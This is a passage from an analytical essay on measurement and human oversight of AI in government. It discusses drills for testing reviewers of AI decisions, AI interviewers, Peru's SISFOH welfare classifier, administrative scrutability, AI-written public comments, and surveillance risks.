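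The other case is the Hubble Space Telescope, whose first pictures were blurred because a faulty instrument had led the contractor to grind the mirror to the wrong shape. Gasser and colleagues write that the contractor used no effective independent cross-check. But NASA's investigation found that two other instruments had shown signs of the flaw and staff had dismissed them as less accurate. Having several measures therefore helps only if someone has a duty to act when the measures disagree.

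Inquiry can also turn into a formality. Minutes showing that affected users attended a meeting are no better evidence of effective control than a signature. The timing of intervention, a question raised in an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, matters because a panel that meets every three months can do little about a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour. Inquiry also gives regulators more discretion, and it is easier for outsiders to prove that a company broke a numerical limit than that a panel asked the wrong questions.

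Expiry dates also have a drawback. If regulators replace a measure every few years, nobody can use it to detect a slow decline like the one in Key West's trophy fish. Also, not every measure decays. A secret test that developers don't train on or compete over could remain useful for years.

### Drills, surprise tests and running counts

In 2014 US airport screeners found 2,212 guns in carry-on bags, a record at the time. The next year, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The record may have meant only that more passengers were carrying guns, because the count leaves out the guns that screeners missed.

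Supervisors could test people who review an AI's decisions in the same way. They might add 100 deliberate errors to a month's work and count how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers catch 60, their true success rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. Many airport X-ray machines already add images of weapons to pictures of real bags. The added images also help with the problem that Wolfe and colleagues found, because screeners see threats more often.

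| Part of control | Running count | Drill or surprise test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Staff with a current qualification | Staff do a sample of the work without AI |
| Review | Decisions that people approved or changed | Reviewers face deliberate errors without knowing which cases contain them |
| Reversal | Offices with a written back-up plan | An office runs for a day with the AI switched off |
| Appeal | Complaints received and closed | Testers try to get a wrong decision corrected, and time how long it takes |

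These tests have drawbacks that running counts do not. A hospital that switches off its AI to test its doctors might miss a cancer, so it would be safer to have them read old scans whose results are already known. Deliberate errors are dangerous if someone forgets to remove them. Staff who know the date of a drill can practise for it, as Volkswagen prepared for the emissions test, and a surprise test covers only a small sample. Running counts cover every case, so a regulator could use them to decide where to send testers, such as an office whose approval times have suddenly halved.

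Human control is much harder to test across a whole society than in a single institution. A benefits office can switch off its software for a day, but a parliament cannot rehearse banning a system that banks, hospitals and the army all use. Even if each institution passed its own drill, they might all need the same few experts in a real emergency.

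## Whether AI can count more of what matters

Most official indicators are numbers, partly because an office can add up numbers but could never read a full account of every citizen's life. The officials Scott describes simplified for much the same reason, since they had few clerks and many villages. A language model can read more testimony in a day than a ministry's staff could in years. If states left things out because reading took too much labor, AI removes that cause, and the worry about losing unmeasured values may no longer apply.

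Cost was not the only reason some goods went uncounted, though. The German foresters could have counted nuts and thatching leaves on their sample plots, but didn't because the crown could not sell them. So the objection succeeds only if AI can describe an uncounted good well, someone with power acts on the description, and the description stays accurate once people can gain by changing it.

### Descriptions in place of scores

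Kommers and colleagues base their hopes for AI on a distinction popularized by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description records only what someone did, such as raising a thumb. A thick description also explains what the act meant to the people present, since a raised thumb is an insult in some places. A music service has thin data about its listeners. It records which artists they return to, but not whether they were working or entertaining friends, or whether they love a song for its beat or its words.

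Until recently only people could write thick descriptions, which kept the studies small. Kommers and colleagues propose to automate part of a standard method called qualitative coding. A researcher looking for distress in social media posts writes a guide to the signs, such as how people punctuate when they are enraged. Assistants then score each post from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Every new study needs a new guide, usually written by an expert. Kommers and colleagues want a language model to write and apply the guide for each situation, while professional coders score a sample of the same material as a check.

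This method still ends in a score from 0 to 3. An office that receives only the scores has another thin description, but unlike the reader of a census table, it can return to the text when a score looks wrong. Kommers and colleagues also want systems to preserve conflicting interpretations instead of averaging them, and to distinguish what something means to people from how much it means to them. They ran no experiments, and they leave open whether models can interpret as well as trained people and whether institutions could use the results without stripping out their nuance.

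### What AI interviewers have learned

Experiments with AI interviewers provide some evidence. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had one talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long-running national survey as that person would. The model matched people's answers about 69 percent of the time. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time. Relative to that standard, the model scored

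0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

A model given only basic facts such as each person's age, sex, race and political leaning scored about 0.71. The interviews raised the score a good deal, though these standard categories accounted for most of it. But the survey has fixed questions and answers, so it can't show whether the transcripts contained anything that such questions leave out.

Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel (2024) came closer to capturing the uncounted goods by having an AI interviewer ask people what gives their lives meaning. Sociologists who read the transcripts judged the AI to be about as good at interviewing as an average human expert.

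Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) tried to record people's values by having a chatbot ask 500 Americans how an AI system should advise people on divisive matters such as abortion. The chatbot helped each participant put into words what they thought deserved attention. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would have grown wiser, and the researchers combined the judgements into a network. About 89 percent of participants said the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the network was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest.

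Approval is weak evidence here because the chatbot helped draft the statements people approved. Someone who accepts a machine's neat summary of their values may be taking on the summary's version of them, which resembles value capture. Kommers and colleagues cite a related finding that people rate the same events as more or less meaningful depending on the story around them. An interviewer who helps tell the story can therefore change people's answers.

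These studies show that AI can collect detailed accounts from far more people than human interviewers could, and can predict many of their opinions. None of them shows that the accounts reveal a loss that ordinary surveys miss. Researchers could test this by interviewing people in similar towns, some of which had recently lost their last pub or library. If readers could pick out those towns from general conversations about local life, the method would have detected something that no official indicator records.

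### Acting on what people say

Better descriptions can change decisions when somebody wants to use them. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A voice AI interviewed some and human recruiters interviewed others, but recruiters made every hiring decision. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, and 17 percent more applicants were still in the job a month later. The employer had a strong reason to use what it learned, because a bad choice would cost it money.

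A public agency may have no such reason. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines 22 documents about three American systems and describes a "legibility trap". Agencies must document public participation, so they decide in advance what counts as participation, and the most threatening objections fit none of the categories.

Their clearest example is the risk score that child-welfare staff use in Allegheny County. An official document mentions six community meetings about the project. The people consulted included caseworkers, service providers, foundations and a family court judge, but no document records that families scored by the system took part. In separate research, affected families objected that the score treats poverty as a danger to children. The official documents discuss accuracy and data ownership but don't answer that objection.

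Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without the council's approval. When it came up for renewal in 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena think the record reduced testimony about injustice to a preference. But Petty's objection was clear, and describing it better might not have changed any votes. The case is better evidence that the council disagreed with her, or did not need her support, than that it could not understand her.

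Oakland gave objections more weight. Its council can approve new surveillance technology only after considering a privacy commission's advice and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute its partial success to a power of refusal written into law beforehand, an oversight body outside the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reviews. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents they had requested. An AI assistant could have helped them read the documents, but they would still have needed the city to release them.

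Pandey and Saxena also predict that more sophisticated records will filter out the same objections "at a higher resolution". Their cases don't test this, since none compares a crude record with a detailed one and no agency used a language model to record what people said. They chose the three cases to illustrate different forms of the trap, so these can't show how common it is. They say a public AI system would refute their argument if a well-run design process gave the community real control over it without any outside legal authority.

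Officials who want to listen to people still have to choose between them. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi deny that AI will bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Officials pursue goals that can't be measured on a common scale, and, as the political scientist Herbert Simon argued, they usually settle for an option that is good enough. *AI as Social Technology* treats an AI model as one more simplified picture of the world, to be studied alongside the ones people already use. Detailed descriptions of every family on a housing list might even make it harder to decide who goes first, because officials would see how much each family stands to lose.

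### Peru's household register

Peru's welfare agencies rely on SISFOH, an automated system that classifies households as not poor, poor or very poor, using facts such as salary, electricity consumption and vehicle ownership. For *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, Gualdi and Ong (2025) interviewed six senior policymakers, including three former ministers, about the use of SISFOH during the COVID-19 pandemic.

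The government used SISFOH to decide who should get an emergency payment of 380 soles, about $110. Many people who had just lost their income still counted as "not poor". Some households that needed the money got nothing while others got it wrongly, and these errors affected nearly 10 percent of recipients. Officials kept the categories at first because the system was familiar to them and much of the welfare state depended on it.

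Peruvian officials later worked around this with what they called reverse targeting, which needed less information about each person and so reached people they had missed. For one payment, a former minister explained, staff took the national identity register, removed everyone who still had a formal job, and paid the rest. Successive payments eventually reached almost everybody.

A second study of the same system reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. According to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi traced how the system gathers administrative data, turns the data into classes and uses the classes to support welfare decisions. Cordella and Gualdi (2026) argue in *AI public value creation* that the calculation came to look objective, that its categories narrowed the idea of public value, and that staff lost room to adapt. They call the result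 lock-in, because a debatable definition of who deserves help is built into software that is difficult to revise through democratic politics.

The emergency payments are partial evidence against lock-in, because ministers changed who received help without rebuilding the software, though it took a pandemic to make them do it. Gualdi and Ong also interviewed only policymakers, who could not say much about what excluded families had tried to tell the government. Colombia also scores poor households, and Malik's *Coding Welfare* finds that the officials who run the data systems there hold different ideas of poverty and fairness, so the software does not settle those questions by itself.

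SISFOH also sounds more like a formula than a language model. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating such different systems as the same. In its sample of highly cited papers, 31 percent cited the dangers or benefits of one type of system and then studied another, and 41 percent drew conclusions too general for the system they had studied. Peru's experience is good evidence of what happens when software applies old categories to a changed world, but we can't infer much from it about a system that could read a street vendor's own account of losing her income.

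### Reading the government

AI could also help people examine the state. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) uses the term "scrutability" for how well outsiders can understand officials, and describes it as something like the inverse of Scott's legibility. Governments need experts to manage complicated technologies, but judges, legislators and voters struggle to follow the experts' decisions. Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court said in one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

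American law has coped mainly by having courts check whether an agency kept a record, considered public comments and gave reasons. Courts seldom ask whether the agency's decision was right. These procedures have become a burden themselves. For example, the government took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation.

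With AI, Caputo argues, a judge or a member of the public could question a record of that size directly and find the assumptions on which the decision depends. He also proposes three rules for agencies that use AI themselves, which in the United States reported 3,611 uses in their 2025 inventory:

- They would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- If a change to a model in effect changed the rule it applies, they would have to go through a new legal process.
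- Courts would defer to them for auditing their systems properly, instead of for being experts.

Caputo thinks agencies could begin with current technology, but he is less sure that AI could check whether a decision was right in substance, which he considers more speculative. Some governments do not yet keep adequate records. *Artificial Intelligence Implementation in the Peruvian Public Sector* (2025) covers 22 applications in 17 state bodies and reports that they lack technical documentation on transparency, bias and effects on people's rights. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a bureaucracy can always adopt AI in ways that increase its legitimacy, but only if it carefully designs both the software and the institution.

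In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, a reply to an essay by Caputo, the economist Broughel (2026) argues that an agency's published reasons may not be its real ones. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI will help them produce better-looking justifications for what they already planned to do. Caputo answers that the incentives could change once Congress, courts and the public use AI to oversee decisions directly, though he agrees that the law will probably have to change too.

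Outsiders such as courts could check an agency's stated reasons against its conduct across thousands of cases, just as Google checked its model's reasoning against its solutions. If officials say that a certain level of risk justified one rule, a similar risk should usually justify another. AI makes that comparison practical for the first time, and faking years of consistency would be harder for an agency than polishing one explanation. Caputo's proposal hasn't been tested, so it is unknown whether any court will do this.

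### When people write for the reader

Public comments on American regulations show how a description can lose its value. Almost all of the 52 federal offices surveyed by the Government Accountability Office said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules. Broughel explains that a detailed comment used to require expertise and perhaps a lawyer, so officials could infer that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. AI lets anyone produce an expert-sounding comment with little effort. Fraud was already widespread in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its internet rules, nearly 18 million of them fabricated, according to New York's attorney general. If officials start to ignore comments in general, people with real knowledge will have less reason to write.

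Job applications have also become less informative. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied a website where employers hire freelancers. Before language models, employers valued a letter tailored to the job, because more able and more interested workers were more likely to write one. Afterwards, employers could learn much less from the letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

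Kommers and colleagues believe that every metric eventually fails as a proxy, and they offer thick description as an alternative. But comments and cover letters, which are also verbal and full of context, became less useful once people could produce them with little effort. Goodhart's law still applies to a rich description if a rule or someone's salary depends on it.

A more meaningful target can still be distorted. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", which it scored partly by counting comments and reshares. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which the company's researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage.

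Descriptions should stay reliable for longer if pay and funding don't depend on them. A government could have an AI interviewer ask a random sample of residents each year what has become worse where they live, without using the answers to set managers' pay or towns' funding. Residents would have little reason to exaggerate, and officials would have little reason to coach them. But answers with no consequences are also easy to ignore. If a nursing home's income depends on what residents tell the interviewer, the home is more likely to act on their complaints, but its staff are also more likely to coach residents on what to say.

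Catalini and colleagues expect whatever becomes measurable to become automatable too, which would put another kind of pressure on any good that AI could measure reliably. If a hospital could score nurses' kindness accurately, a developer could train a chatbot to earn high scores. Some patients might be content with the chatbot, but others might want a person to care about them, and the score would not measure whether anyone did.

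### Privacy and power

In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants, in a country of some 16 million. People had to listen to the telephone calls it tapped and read the letters it opened. The expense of handling detailed information made Scott's officials simplify, and it also limited how closely a government could watch its people. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge that a state could police thought by automating the reading of personal data. The Amsterdam map of 1941 shows what an occupier could do with just one category and an address.

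Finer categories can also be harder to resist. Farrell and Fourcade point out in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023) that machine learning can place people in narrow groups that change with their behaviour. Netflix, for instance, sorts viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities". People can accept, reject or organise around a category such as "married" or "Irish", but only if they know it exists. *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) adds that AI may make the world legible to other software but not to the person in charge, so an official might be unable to explain the category either.

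Their main example is credit. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, mostly poor and Black, a practice called redlining that anyone could see on a map. After the law banned such open discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores. Newer systems may use signals as weak as the average charge of a phone's battery. Two people rejected by such a system for the same reason are unlikely to find each other, let alone protest together.

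This argument is strong on the loss of a means of protest but weaker on the overall harm. Redlining lasted for decades even though people could see it, so a visible category does not guarantee justice. The argument also applies less to descriptions in words. A woman reading an official account of her household can say which sentence is false, but she can hardly dispute a correlation with her phone battery. This helps her only if officials show her the account and base their decision on it, rather than on a hidden score that a model derives from it.

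The effect of better information also depends heavily on whom officials obey. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), Farrell contrasts two hopes for AI in government. Supporters of DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal administration, wanted a bureaucracy that carries out its leader's programme, and saw AI as a way around officials who resist. Other reformers want to give officials more freedom to respond to the public and to revise their goals as they learn. The same software could serve either group. For example, a model that reads every citizen's complaint could help an official fix the problem or find the person who complained.

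People can limit this risk if they can choose what to reveal. The Americans who spent two hours telling Park's interviewer their life stories had agreed to take part, and anyone who found it intrusive could decline. A system that infers the same facts from messages, purchases and movements gives people no such choice. It also prevents officials from learning how many people would refuse, which can tell them a good deal, as it could in Tanzania before 1973.
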